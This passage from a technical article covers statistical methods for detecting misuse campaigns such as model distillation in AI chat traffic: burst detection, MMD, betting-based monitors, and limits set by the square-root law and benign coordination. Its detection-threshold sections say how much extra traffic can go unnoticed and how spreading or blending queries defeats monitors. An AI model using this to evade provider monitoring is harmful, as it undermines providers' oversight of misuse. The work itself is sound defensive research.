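where Cⱼ(t) is the lowest cost of any sequence that is in state j in week t. The charge for entering a burst is what makes the method useful. One odd week often isn't worth the charge, and a quiet week in the middle of a long burst doesn't split it in two, because the program would have to pay again to re-enter.

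Kleinberg tried a version with more than two states on 34,344 of his own emails. For the word "prelim", Cornell University's term for exams other than finals, it found three long bursts that matched three courses he had taught. Each long burst contained two shorter ones around the exams. He also applied the two-state version to the titles of computer science papers and found a burst of "how" from 1982 to 1988, caused by a fashion for titles such as "How to construct random functions". A monitor of prompts could just as easily pick up a new fashion in prompting.

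The result for companion chat depends heavily on the settings. If s is 2, the burst state has a 10% share, and a week at 6.9% fits the normal 5% better, so the method would miss the campaign however long it lasted. If s is 1.4, the burst share is 7%, and treating one week at 6.9% as a burst lowers the cost by about 34, far more than the entry charge of ln 100, or 4.6. But treating an ordinary week at 6.5% as a burst also lowers the cost, by about 20, so the method would flag that week too. The cost formula, like the σ of 0.22 points above, accounts only for sampling variation, and a provider would have to raise γ to compensate.

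The method works best on a finished archive. A provider could rerun it every week, but the state that the program assigns to the latest week may change when later weeks are added.

### Comparing messages without naming topics

The tests so far all require messages to be sorted into topics, and a campaign on a new subject may be hidden inside an existing topic. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the need for topics by comparing the embeddings of two sets of messages directly. Any function that gives each message a score has an average score over the window and another over the baseline. MMD is the largest difference between these two averages that any function in a permitted class can produce. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives this definition and a formula for computing MMD without trying the functions one by one.

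The formula uses a kernel, k(x, y), which measures how similar two embeddings are. With a common choice of kernel, it is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. In words,

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the baseline − 2 × average similarity between the two

and in symbols, for n window messages x and m baseline messages y,

MMD² = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / nm] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

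where the first two sums leave out each message's similarity to itself. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. A group of unusually similar messages in the window raises the first average. If the averages were 0.42 within the window, 0.40 within the baseline and 0.40 between them, MMD² would be 0.42 + 0.40 − 0.80, or 0.02.

MMD² is proportional to the square of the campaign's share of the messages, so halving that share cuts the expected score to a quarter. The random noise in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the window size.

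#### How well it detects attempts to copy a model

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested MMD on model extraction, the kind of copying that the distillation campaigns against Claude attempted. The test used 14 pairs of attack and normal queries. In one pair, the attack queries were generated medical questions and the normal ones were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In most of the others, the attack queries came from Wikipedia text and the normal ones from a standard dataset, such as film reviews or news stories.

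The detector needs no examples of attacks. Liu, Guo and Dong put 80% of the normal queries in a reference pool, drew 1,000 pairs of batches from it and calculated MMD² for each pair. They set the alarm limit at the 95th percentile of these scores. The detector compared each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 reference batches and averaged the results. For each pair of datasets, they tested 50 normal windows and 50 windows at each campaign share, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

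The detector raised an alarm on 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59.0% of windows in which attack queries made up 5% of the messages, 93.7% at a share of 10%, and 100% at 25% and above. Averaging over 20 reference batches kept the false-alarm rate below the 5% that might be expected from a limit at the 95th percentile. With only one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%.

None of the six rival methods did better overall than MMD. The closest, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of the normal ones, detected 70.5% of windows at a 5% share but raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal windows. A provider that judged one window an hour would get more than three false alarms a day from that method and about one every two weeks from MMD.

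Larger windows greatly improved detection. In a separate test on five of the pairs, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile raised detection further, to 83.6%, but also raised the false alarm rate from zero to 1.6%.

These results are probably better than a provider would get. In 13 of the 14 pairs, the attack and normal queries came from different sources, so the detector could use any difference in style or length as well as the attack. In the other pair, both used the same reading-comprehension questions, but the attack put each one inside a template. MMD detected that attack in every window, even when it made up only 5% of the queries. It did equally well at telling Wikipedia-based queries from film reviews.

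Detection was much worse when attack and normal traffic were more alike. In two of the Wikipedia-based attacks, the normal traffic was reading-comprehension and yes/no questions. MMD detected only 4% of windows in both cases when the attack made up 5% of traffic, and 61% and 51% when it made up 10%. On the medical questions, the pair most like a chatbot's real traffic, MMD detected 47% of windows at a 5% share, with large differences between the three seeds, and 100% at 10%.

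The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is also unrealistically low, because the normal test windows came from the same datasets as the reference pool and so contained no effects of holidays, news or gradual drift. The rate therefore measures little more than random sampling variation, which for companion chat was a small part of the weekly variation. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* includes MMD in a harder test, on whole weeks of real WildChat traffic.

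The baseline must also be free of attack queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong contaminated 1% of the reference pool with attack queries, detection at a 5% campaign share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% of the pool contaminated, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows with a 5% campaign share, because the baseline now resembled the campaign windows rather than the clean ones. If a campaign was already running when the provider collected its baseline, the detector could therefore treat it as normal and raise alarms when it stopped.

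### Narrow tests and broad tests

The z-score for companion chat is a narrow test that is sensitive to changes in companion chat but does not detect a campaign about tax forms. MMD and the divergence of the whole mix are broad tests. They can respond to almost any change, but they also pick up the random variation in everything they cover.

A simple example illustrates the size of this penalty. Suppose a provider has z-scores for 100 independent topics and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. A campaign raises one score by three standard deviations. A test of that topic alone would detect the campaign 91% of the time. If the provider tested all 100 topics separately, with a threshold high enough to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it would raise an alarm about 40% of the time. A test that summed the squares of the 100 scores would do so only about 16% of the time, but it would work better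 if the campaign had shifted many topics slightly.

Looking at the data first and then testing whatever seems to have changed normally makes the false-alarm rate far too high, because some topic is always up by chance.

### Monitoring by betting

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, found a way for a monitor to learn what to look for without losing control of false alarms. The program in effect bets that the data have changed. Before each new message arrives, it uses the earlier ones to choose a scoring function f that should give higher values after the change. It then scores the new message and subtracts the average score of a fixed set of calibration messages from before monitoring began. The difference is the return on the bet:

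rₜ = f(new message) − average of f over the calibration messages

The program's wealth M starts at 0 and follows the rule

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

where λ, the size of the bet, was 0.5 in the experiments. The 1 added to the old wealth is a new stake at every step, which the method needs because the change could begin at any time.

Suppose f is 1 for companion chat and 0 for anything else, and 5% of the calibration messages are companion chat. A companion chat message multiplies the wealth by 1.475, and any other message multiplies it by 0.975. If companion chat is still 5% of the traffic, the multipliers average 1, and the bets gain nothing on average. If its share rises to 6.9%, the average multiplier is 1.0095, and the gains compound.

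The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches a limit of 1/α. If nothing has changed, the expected wealth comes only from the stakes, which add 1 per message, so reaching a limit of 300 takes at least 300 messages on average. This average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, replaces the false-alarm rate per window. The other measure of performance is the detection delay, here the average number of messages between the change and the alarm.

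The guarantee holds for any f that the program chooses before reading the new message and without using the calibration messages. It is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, but 30 calibration messages were enough in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which covered run lengths of up to 10,000. A service that receives a million messages a day would need a run length of 30 million to keep false alarms to one a month, and probably many more calibration messages. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary traffic stays the same, so a holiday would count as a change.

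#### How a language model chooses what to watch

One version of the program chooses f from embeddings. Another has a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, propose concepts to watch, in four steps:

1. The model lists key phrases for each past text.
2. A clustering program groups the phrases into 25 topics. A statistical test then estimates when a change may have begun and which topics changed most.
3. The model reads the phrases from those topics and proposes yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.
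4. The model answers each question for every past text. The test runs again on the answers and keeps the few questions that best separate the texts before the estimated change from those after it.

A simple classifier then combines the answers to the questions into a score. This makes the test narrow, but the program can choose a new target as evidence comes in. An investigator can also use the questions to see what may have changed.

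Zhou and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of data. In a stream of restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. In streams of bird photographs, they raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. They also used data from rheumatology clinics at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI tool drafts clinical notes. They compared the edits doctors made to these drafts in the 60 days before a February 2026 update to the tool with the edits made in the 60 days after it.

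On the reviews, the monitor that used the language model's concepts had the shortest detection delay, except for one that was given the true difference between the two sets of reviews and was only slightly faster. A fixed monitor that compared each review with a written description of the correct change was surprisingly slow, so knowing the subject of a shift isn't enough if the description fits the embeddings badly. On the bird photographs, the fastest monitor averaged the wealth of the concept and embedding versions, and the concept version came second.

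On the clinical notes, the embedding and combined versions were fastest, probably because the update changed the drafts in many ways at once. But the hospital's staff found the concepts more useful. In one run, the share of edits that removed unnecessary or irrelevant content fell from 91% to 68%, which matched doctors' reports that the new drafts were more concise. Zhou and colleagues caution that a concept may only be correlated with the real cause, so an expert must still interpret it.

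None of these streams concerned misuse, and each had at most 350 texts. The concept version typically cost $2.26 per stream of reviews. At that rate, reading a million messages a day would cost roughly $6,000, about twelve times the estimate for Clio. A provider would probably use the concept version on a sample or on topics that a cheaper test had already flagged. The changes were also much larger than most campaigns would cause in a provider's traffic. The smallest change Zhou and colleagues created was 36 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the companion chat campaign.

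## How much of the traffic must change before it shows

In the companion chat example, a campaign that sent 2% of the messages produced a z-score of 2.1, which ordinary weeks reach about once a year. A much smaller campaign would not have stood out from ordinary weeks. Sokolovsky and colleagues' study of micro-events comes closest to testing how small a detectable change can be. They combined topics, sentiment scores and seven-day windows to find out whether posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers, change when a new version of a software package comes out. A release is not misuse, but its date is on record, so researchers know exactly which weeks a monitor should have flagged.

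### Software releases on Stack Overflow

Sokolovsky and colleagues took a copy of the whole forum, about 65 million posts up to June 2018, and kept the posts that mentioned any of seven packages connected with Django, a tool for building websites. Each package needed at least 1,000 followers on the code-sharing site GitHub and at least 1% as many posts as Django. This left 777,812 distinct posts, about 85% of them on Django or on Selenium, a tool for testing websites. The researchers took release dates from Libraries.io, a public database, and sorted the releases into major updates, minor updates and patches.

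The researchers divided the posts into seven-day windows in two ways. The first used calendar weeks and compared weeks that contained a release with weeks that did not. The second started a window on the day of each release and compared it with the second week of any 14 days without a release. The calendar version is closer to a provider's situation, because a provider does not know in advance when a campaign will start. The researchers also tried daily windows, but these would have needed a busier forum and faster reactions.

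Each window then went through the same steps:

1. The program removed code and formatting from the posts.
2. It found the topics in each post, either with LDA, which was set to 14 topics, or with a block model. A block model treats posts and words as a network and looks for groups that are closely connected. It chooses the number of topics itself, and here it found hundreds.
3. VADER gave each post four sentiment numbers: positive, negative, neutral and overall.
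4. The program averaged all these figures over the window and converted them to z-scores.

Finally, the researchers trained classifiers to tell windows with a release from windows without one. They tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and random forest and CatBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They trained the classifiers on the earliest 60% of the posts, up to July 2015, and tested them on the rest. They built 84 models, one for each combination of the three classifiers, two kinds of topic and 14 sets of packages, release types and windows.

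### Seven models out of 84

Sokolovsky and colleagues scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the fraction of the model's alarms that are correct) against recall (the fraction of events it finds) as the alarm limit changes. They calculated the area once with releases as the target and once with quiet windows as the target, then averaged the two, which gives a baseline of 0.5. Of the 84 models, 77 scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

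To rule out luck, they shuffled the labels of the windows 1,000 times and checked how often a model did as well on the shuffled labels. About four of 84 useless models would pass such a test at the usual 5% level. Sixteen passed, which suggests that the forum did change a little around releases, although the models shared data and so were not 16 separate pieces of evidence. After a correction for the number of tests, seven remained:

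| Packages | Release type | Window starts | Topics | Classifier | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All seven | Minor | Release day | Block model | Random forest | 0.75 |
| Django | Minor | Release day | Block model | Random forest | 0.55 |
| All seven | Patch | Release day | Block model | Logistic regression | 0.51 |
| All seven | Patch | Calendar week | Block model | Random forest | 0.51 |
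| All seven | Minor | Release day | LDA | CatBoost | 0.51 |
| All seven | Patch | Release day | LDA | CatBoost | 0.51 |
| All seven | Minor | Calendar week | LDA | CatBoost | 0.51 |

Five of the seven scored 0.51. Such a result can be statistically significant but useless to anyone who has to act on the alarms.

No other result in the study supports the much higher score of 0.75. On the same windows, the other two classifiers scored 0.50 with the block model's topics, and random forest scored 0.59 with LDA's. The second-highest score in the study, 0.70, failed the corrected test, and by another standard measure that model was no better than chance at ranking windows with a release above windows without one. The windows behind the 0.75 also overlapped, because releases across the seven packages were often less than a week apart, so one post could count in several windows. The windows were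 therefore less independent than the shuffling test assumes, and the result may be less certain than it looks.

With calendar weeks, the version that most resembles a provider's task, no model scored above 0.56.

Sokolovsky and colleagues concluded that the mix of topics does change when releases happen, and the results from the 16 models give that some support. In the published version, they call the performance "unsatisfactory for reliable event detection" and say that it has to improve before anyone applies the method to real problems. They also suggest that the approach might eventually help to detect emerging scams, illegal products and fraud schemes, but they did not test any of these uses.

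### No support for sentiment

The study is also one of the few direct tests of whether sentiment helps reveal a micro-event. Sokolovsky and colleagues examined one logistic regression model in detail, the one for minor releases of Selenium, because it fitted the training data well. The model started with 14 LDA topics and four VADER sentiment scores. An automatic selection step kept ten topics and two sentiment scores, the positive score and the overall score.

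Four topics were significant after correction: testing, servers, template tags, and forms and models. A rise of one standard deviation in the testing topic roughly tripled the odds that a window contained a release. Neither sentiment feature was significant after correction. The positive score had a p-value of 0.015 and the overall score 0.048. Both would pass a single test at 0.05, but with this many features, the correction required the next smallest p-value to be below about 0.006. In the model, a release was more likely when the positive score was higher but less likely when the overall score was higher, which is hard to explain because the two scores normally rise together. A random forest fitted to the same data kept six features, all topics.

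The four topics that stood out before July 2015 did not help the models on later posts, so it would be wrong to conclude that topics worked here and sentiment did not. On those posts, the regression scored 0.46, slightly below the baseline, and the random forest and CatBoost models put every window in the more common class. This may be because the forum's usual subjects had changed. A provider faces the same problem as its baseline ages.

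This was also a weak test of sentiment because VADER, as the researchers acknowledge, is not designed for technical text. They chose it over tools trained on software discussions because they wanted a method that would work in other fields too. A better tool might find more, but there would still be little sentiment to detect in prompts, since Nam and colleagues classed roughly nine in ten of them as neutral. Until a study finds otherwise, a provider has no good reason to expect a campaign to change average sentiment noticeably.

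### The 25% threshold

Nobody knew what fraction of the forum posts in a release week were related to the release, so the forum data could not be used to measure how large a reaction has to be before a model detects it. Sokolovsky and colleagues therefore generated artificial posts and set the fraction themselves.

They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the forum posts. It wrote about 1.1 million background messages without any prompt and about 155,000 event-related messages, each continuing one of 100 seed phrases. Each seed phrase combined a noun connected with rules, people or products with a verb for adding or removing something, on the assumption that an event in a community usually changes its rules, people or products.

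The researchers built 335 windows of messages. A quarter of them mixed event-related messages with background, and the rest contained only background. They repeated the test with event-related shares from 10% to 45%, in steps of five percentage points, and made 15 shuffled versions at each share. They used only LDA topics and sentiment, because the block model needed too much memory.

The threshold was the lowest share at which a model did significantly better than chance, with each share judged by the worst of its 15 versions. This threshold was 25%, where CatBoost beat chance at the 5% significance level and random forest at the 1% level. The three classifiers performed about equally well overall.

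This fits the weak results on the real forum. Judging by the synthetic test, most models would fail if the posts prompted by a release usually made up much less than a quarter of a week's posts.

### Why 25% is not a constant

The 25% figure is easy to misread as a general limit on what topic monitoring can detect. The arithmetic from the companion chat example shows why it can't be one. If a topic's usual share is p, a campaign sends a share s of all messages, and a fraction q of the campaign's messages fall under the topic, then the topic's share rises by s(q − p). For the rise to reach z standard deviations, the campaign needs a share of at least

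s = zσ / (q − p)

where σ is the topic's usual variation. With companion chat's usual share of 5% and a limit of three standard deviations, this gives:

| Fraction of the campaign on the topic | Share needed if σ is 0.9 points | Share needed if σ is 0.22 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 4.4% |

The 0.9 points came from the baseline weeks, and chance alone would produce 0.22 points in 10,000 messages. The same test on the same topic can therefore have a threshold anywhere from below 1% to almost 20%. If the campaign's messages have the same topics as everyone else's, q equals p and no share is large enough to detect.

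Several features of the synthetic test probably raised its threshold. The 100 seed phrases covered many subjects, so the event-related messages were spread over several of the 14 broad topics. With 60% of the windows used for training, the classifiers had only about 50 windows with an event to learn from. Judging by the worst of 15 versions was also strict, and some versions at 20% may well have passed. The test was lenient in another way, because a model only had to do better than chance over the whole set of windows and did not have to raise reliable alarms.

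Later detectors can detect campaigns that make up a smaller share of traffic. The MMD detector of Liu, Guo and Dong, which needs neither broad topics nor past campaigns to learn from, caught 59% of windows when the campaign made up 5% of traffic and 94% when it made up 10%. But its threshold, like the 25% one, is not fixed. Detection at a 5% share ranged from 52% to 72% across five embedding models, and detection at a 10% share rose from 4.8% with windows of 100 queries to 93.6% with windows of 1,500.

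### An illustrative topic on a large service

Even a 5% share would be enormous on a large service. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are about tax forms. If only chance affected the count, its standard deviation would be

√(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 100

and 300 extra conversations would reach three standard deviations. They would increase the topic by 3% and make up only 0.003% of the day's traffic.

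But deadlines and news also affect how many people ask about tax. Suppose these make the topic vary by another 10% from day to day, which is a standard deviation of 1,000 conversations. The two sources of variation combine to

√(100² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,005

so a campaign now needs about 3,000 extra conversations to stand out, ten times as many as before. Chance hardly matters any more, and the result depends almost entirely on the 10%. If the topic varied by 18%, as companion chat did from week to week, the campaign would need about 5,400.

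The provider would also have to watch other topics. If it divided its traffic into 1,000 topics of this size and used the stricter limit of 4.3 standard deviations, the figure would be roughly 4,300.

A smaller campaign can still be detected if it lasts longer than a day. An extra 1,000 conversations a day is one standard deviation, which a CUSUM chart detects in about ten days on average. An extra 500 a day would take about 38 days. Both figures assume that daily counts are independent of each other, which is doubtful for a seasonal subject like tax.

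### The size of documented campaigns

Anthropic gives volumes for several campaigns in its September 2026 report. Five of the six in this table are distillation campaigns that it attributes to Chinese AI companies, and the other is the dating-app network:

| Campaign | Volume | Period | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | About 1.6 million |
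| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3 million exchanges | 10 days | About 300,000 |
| Dating apps | 2.36 million messages | Two weeks | About 170,000 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests | 10 days | About 30,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. All six averages are well above 3,000, but it would be hasty to conclude from this that all six campaigns would have stood out in the example.

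A conversation can contain many exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and its reply. At ten exchanges per conversation, Xiaomi's campaign would have amounted to about 2,000 conversations a day, fewer than the 3,000 needed. The dating-app messages involved at least 25,000 people and averaged no more than about 94 per person. If the provider counted each person's messages over the two weeks as one conversation, 25,000 people would add only about 1,800 conversations a day. The figure would be higher if many people talked to several personas or if the provider counted each day's chat separately.

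A campaign can also span many topics. Suppose DeepSeek's exchanges made up 86,000 conversations a day, spread evenly over 50 topics of the size in the example. Each topic would gain about 1,700 conversations, or 1.7 standard deviations, and none would reach the limit. The provider would do better to add up the squared z-scores of all 1,000 topics. That total would be about 3.3 standard deviations above normal, as long as the topics varied independently.

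More extra traffic can go unnoticed in a large topic than in a small one. Alibaba's targets included software engineering, which could easily be one of the largest topics on such a service. If coding made up 40% of the 10 million conversations and varied by only 2% from day to day, a campaign would need 240,000 extra coding conversations to reach three standard deviations. At ten exchanges per conversation, Alibaba's average would be about 160,000 conversations, below that threshold. Moonshot's requests could be even harder to notice because they came from real customers who believed they were using Moonshot's own model. If those customers wanted the same things as Claude's ordinary users, q would be close to p.

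Some of the most worrying activity in Anthropic's report involved very little traffic. One operation that wrote briefings on dissidents for Chinese officials processed 15 to just over 30 foreign news articles a day. A researcher who planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, which is probably at most a few hundred a day. Neither would have made a visible difference to a topic with 10,000 conversations a day. Monitoring topic shares is therefore better suited to detecting misuse that depends on volume, such as fraud and distillation, than misuse that needs only a few good answers.

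### The square-root law

Better methods could lower these thresholds, but not to zero. Research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent such as a photograph, offers a way to estimate how low they can go. Its square-root law describes how much a sender can hide before a watcher can tell that something is there. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a photograph with four times as many elements as another can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection, so the hidden share of the photograph is half as large.

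*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains where the square root comes from, using a radio signal hidden in background noise. A watcher measures the total power received over n short periods. Without a signal, the total averages n times the noise power, but it varies by chance by an amount proportional to √n. If the signal adds much more than that, the watcher notices it. To stay hidden, the sender can therefore add total power only in proportion to √n, so the signal's share of the total shrinks towards zero as n grows.

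Conversations on a topic behave in the same way when only chance affects them. In n conversations, the count on a topic with share p has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). An excess of about that size is indistinguishable from luck, so the excess that can go unnoticed grows with the square root of the traffic. For the 0.1% topic, the number of extra conversations needed to reach three standard deviations would be:

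| Conversations a day | Chance alone | As a share of traffic | With 10% daily variation | As a share of traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 95 | 0.0095% | 315 | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 300 | 0.003% | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 950 | 0.00095% | 30,000 | 0.03% |

If traffic varied only by chance, a larger service would be better at detecting a campaign that made up a given share of its traffic. With 10% variation, that advantage almost disappears, because the variation grows in proportion to the traffic. The square-root law therefore gives a lower bound on the detectable excess. Even an ideal monitor would struggle to detect an excess that small, and a real monitor will usually need a larger one.

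Ordinary variation also limits what a longer window can detect, and the limit depends on how long the variation lasts as well as how large it is. Over 100 days at 10 million conversations a day, chance alone would hide an excess of about 3,000 conversations on the topic, or 30 a day. If the 10% variation is independent from one day to the next, it partly cancels out, and the hidden excess is about 300 a day. If the variation lasts for the whole 100 days, like a change in season or fashion, none of it cancels out and the hidden excess stays at 3,000 a day.

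#### About 51 queries in twelve weeks

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a paper from October 2026, applies the law to distillation. It asks how many useful queries a campaign can send beyond those that ordinary users would send anyway. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that are useful to the campaign, and c the share in the campaign's own traffic. When c is close to p, the divergence between the two is approximately

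d = (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

per query. As with the weekly scores earlier, the best possible test needs a total divergence of about ln(1/α) before it can raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of α. Over n queries, the total is nd. Setting this equal to ln(1/α) and solving for the excess, m = n(c − p), gives

m = √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

In the paper's data, which came from real ChatGPT conversations, p was 1.48%. With α at 1% and 19,680 queries (1,640 a week for twelve weeks), the formula gives an excess of about 51 queries, or roughly four a week. Ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries in the same traffic, so the excess would raise the useful share from 1.48% to about 1.74%.

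The number is close to the rule of thumb above. The count of useful queries varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 17, so 51 is almost exactly three standard deviations.

This is a strict limit on the campaign, but it rests on assumptions that favour the monitor:

- The monitor knows which accounts to watch. The 1,640 weekly queries are those of the campaign's accounts alone, without the rest of the service's traffic to dilute them.
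- It knows the ordinary share of 1.48% exactly, and that share does not drift.
- Queries are independent of one another, which is untrue when many users ask about the same thing at once.
- The monitor uses the best possible test. The twelve weeks are also an average, so such a test would sometimes raise the alarm earlier and sometimes later.

The paper also works out a limit on accounts, rather than queries, for a monitor that does not know which accounts to watch. Suppose the service has 100,000 accounts, and in a typical week 250 of them (0.25%) belong to ordinary users interested in the campaign's subject. The campaign could then add about 14 accounts of the same kind before an ideal test would be expected to detect the change within twelve weeks. With four times as many accounts on the service, that number would rise only to 28. The monitor must still correctly identify what kind of user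 each account belongs to.

Fourteen accounts in 100,000 is 0.014%. The monitors built for the paper fell far short of that limit, and none was usable when the campaign held 2.5% of accounts or fewer.

#### Where the law does not hold

The square-root law holds only under some models. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt" because in some versions of the problem the amount that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to the traffic. Bash and colleagues explain one such case, in which the sender has a complete statistical description of innocent messages and can make the hidden content match it, so more traffic no longer helps the watcher. Here q equals p, and a monitor that looks only at topics has nothing to detect.

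Bash and colleagues attach two conditions to their result that also matter for a provider. Their simple power measurement works only if the watcher knows the average noise level, but a provider has to estimate its baseline from past traffic that may have drifted. They also assume that the watcher knows when the transmission would take place. A watcher who does not know this must monitor a much longer period, which lets the sender hide more. A provider rarely knows when a campaign will begin and often does not know which topic it will affect.

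## Ordinary users who move together

With ordinary day-to-day variation of 10%, the campaign in the tax example needed about 3,000 extra conversations to stand out, rather than 300. The 10% was invented, but real services now publish figures on how much their traffic varies. Tax is one of the more extreme subjects. Anthropic (2026), the June edition of a series of reports on how people use Claude called the Economic Index, found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on April 15 and dropped sharply the next day. A topic with 10,000 conversations a day that grew eightfold would gain 70,000, more than 20 times what the campaign needed.

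### Hours, weekdays and school terms

Most variation is smaller and repeats daily or weekly. Recipe requests to Claude are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, requests for news peak at 7 a.m., and questions about sleep peak around 5 a.m. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, requests about backend architecture fall at weekends, while those about games and quantitative trading rise.

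Use of Microsoft's Copilot follows similar rhythms. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, sampled about 144,000 consumer conversations a day from January to September 2025, or 37.5 million in all. In August, programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, so consistently that the researchers could tell weekdays from weekends by these two topics alone. Conversations about relationships spiked on Valentine's Day. Because the study ranks topics without giving their shares, it is good evidence of when the mix changes but not of how much it changes.

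School terms cause larger and slower shifts. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer service between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Winter breaks explain part of this change. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points elsewhere, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The rest probably came from new users with other interests, many of whom joined after Anthropic advertised at the Super Bowl.

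Exams can concentrate use even more. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that one university course's chatbot had 59.7% of its semester's use in a single exam week. An unrestricted chatbot in the same study had no significant spikes in use. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) reports that students in a physics course sent 92 requests on the day of an exam, compared with 16 and 19 on two earlier busy days. These were small services for single courses, so a general provider would see a much weaker effect.

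A provider can't assume that its users are active at the same times as another provider's. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used one learning assistant most at around 11 a.m. and on Tuesdays. But *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that computer science students were most active from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m.

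### Launches and trends

A provider can allow for regular patterns by comparing Saturdays with Saturdays and one exam season with the last. Product launches are harder to allow for because there may be no earlier launch to compare them with. The share of ChatGPT messages that involved images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image tools, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. After Google launched its Nano Banana image model in late 2025, 10 million people started using its Gemini app within a week, and users created more than 200 million images.

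Some of these users were following the same trend. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Google's Urania system to group 2.1 million image-related Gemini conversations from early 2026, and found 375 clusters of social and viral uses. In one, people asked for pictures of themselves crying with celebrities in a convenience store at night. Others covered Brazil football shirts and outfits for the Met Gala. The researchers kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from social media and the press, so 375 is not an estimate of how many trends a provider would see. People share the prompts for such pictures online, so a provider could receive nearly the same request from thousands of unconnected accounts, a pattern much like that of the distillation campaigns against Claude.

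Traffic also drifts without any event. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that use gradually moved from searching for information towards writing and communication in a sample of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft's workplace Copilot. On the consumer version, programming was much more common in January 2025 than in September. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that topic shares changed substantially over time in Australian ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, although writing often made up between a third and a half of each month's conversations in 2023 and early 2024.

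### The benign-coordination barrier

Benign coordination means that ordinary users ask similar things at the same time for innocent reasons. Hundreds of students can ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts can send the same template from several accounts.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, the independent researcher Snigdha Khilar argues that benign coordination largely determines what a monitor can detect. A monitor that searches for groups of similar accounts will always find some, so its alarm threshold has to be above nearly all the innocent groups. It can then detect a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than those groups. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

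Suppose a provider looks back at 100 weeks without campaigns and scores the most distinctive group in each. The two highest scores are 3.6 and 3.2. A monitor that raises an alarm at any score above 3.2 has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would miss a campaign that scores 3.0, even though that campaign would have been the most distinctive group in almost any of those weeks.

In Khilar's simulation of users of an image classifier, detectors that had caught every campaign caught almost none after each window gained one group of ten innocent accounts making similar requests. The innocent groups scored between 83 and 159 on a measure of how concentrated a group's requests were, while the campaigns scored between 26 and 30.

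### Real conversations with artificial campaigns

The main tests used real conversations from WildChat. Khilar treated each hashed internet address (an address replaced by a code that never changes) as an account. This is an approximation, because people in one office may share an address and one person may use several. The monitor had no payment or device data, so it used only the messages and the account that sent each one.

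Khilar added artificial campaigns to these conversations. In each one-week window, 50 campaign accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 messages. Each sent about 33, roughly as many as a typical ordinary account, so none stood out by volume. Most campaigns took their prompts from collections that developers use to train models, such as MetaMathQA, a set of machine-written maths problems.

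The conversations came from two periods:

- The development data held about one million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024. Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing and made every design choice on this data.
- The untouched data covered 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. Khilar froze the whole system, wrote down 13 predictions and ran it once.

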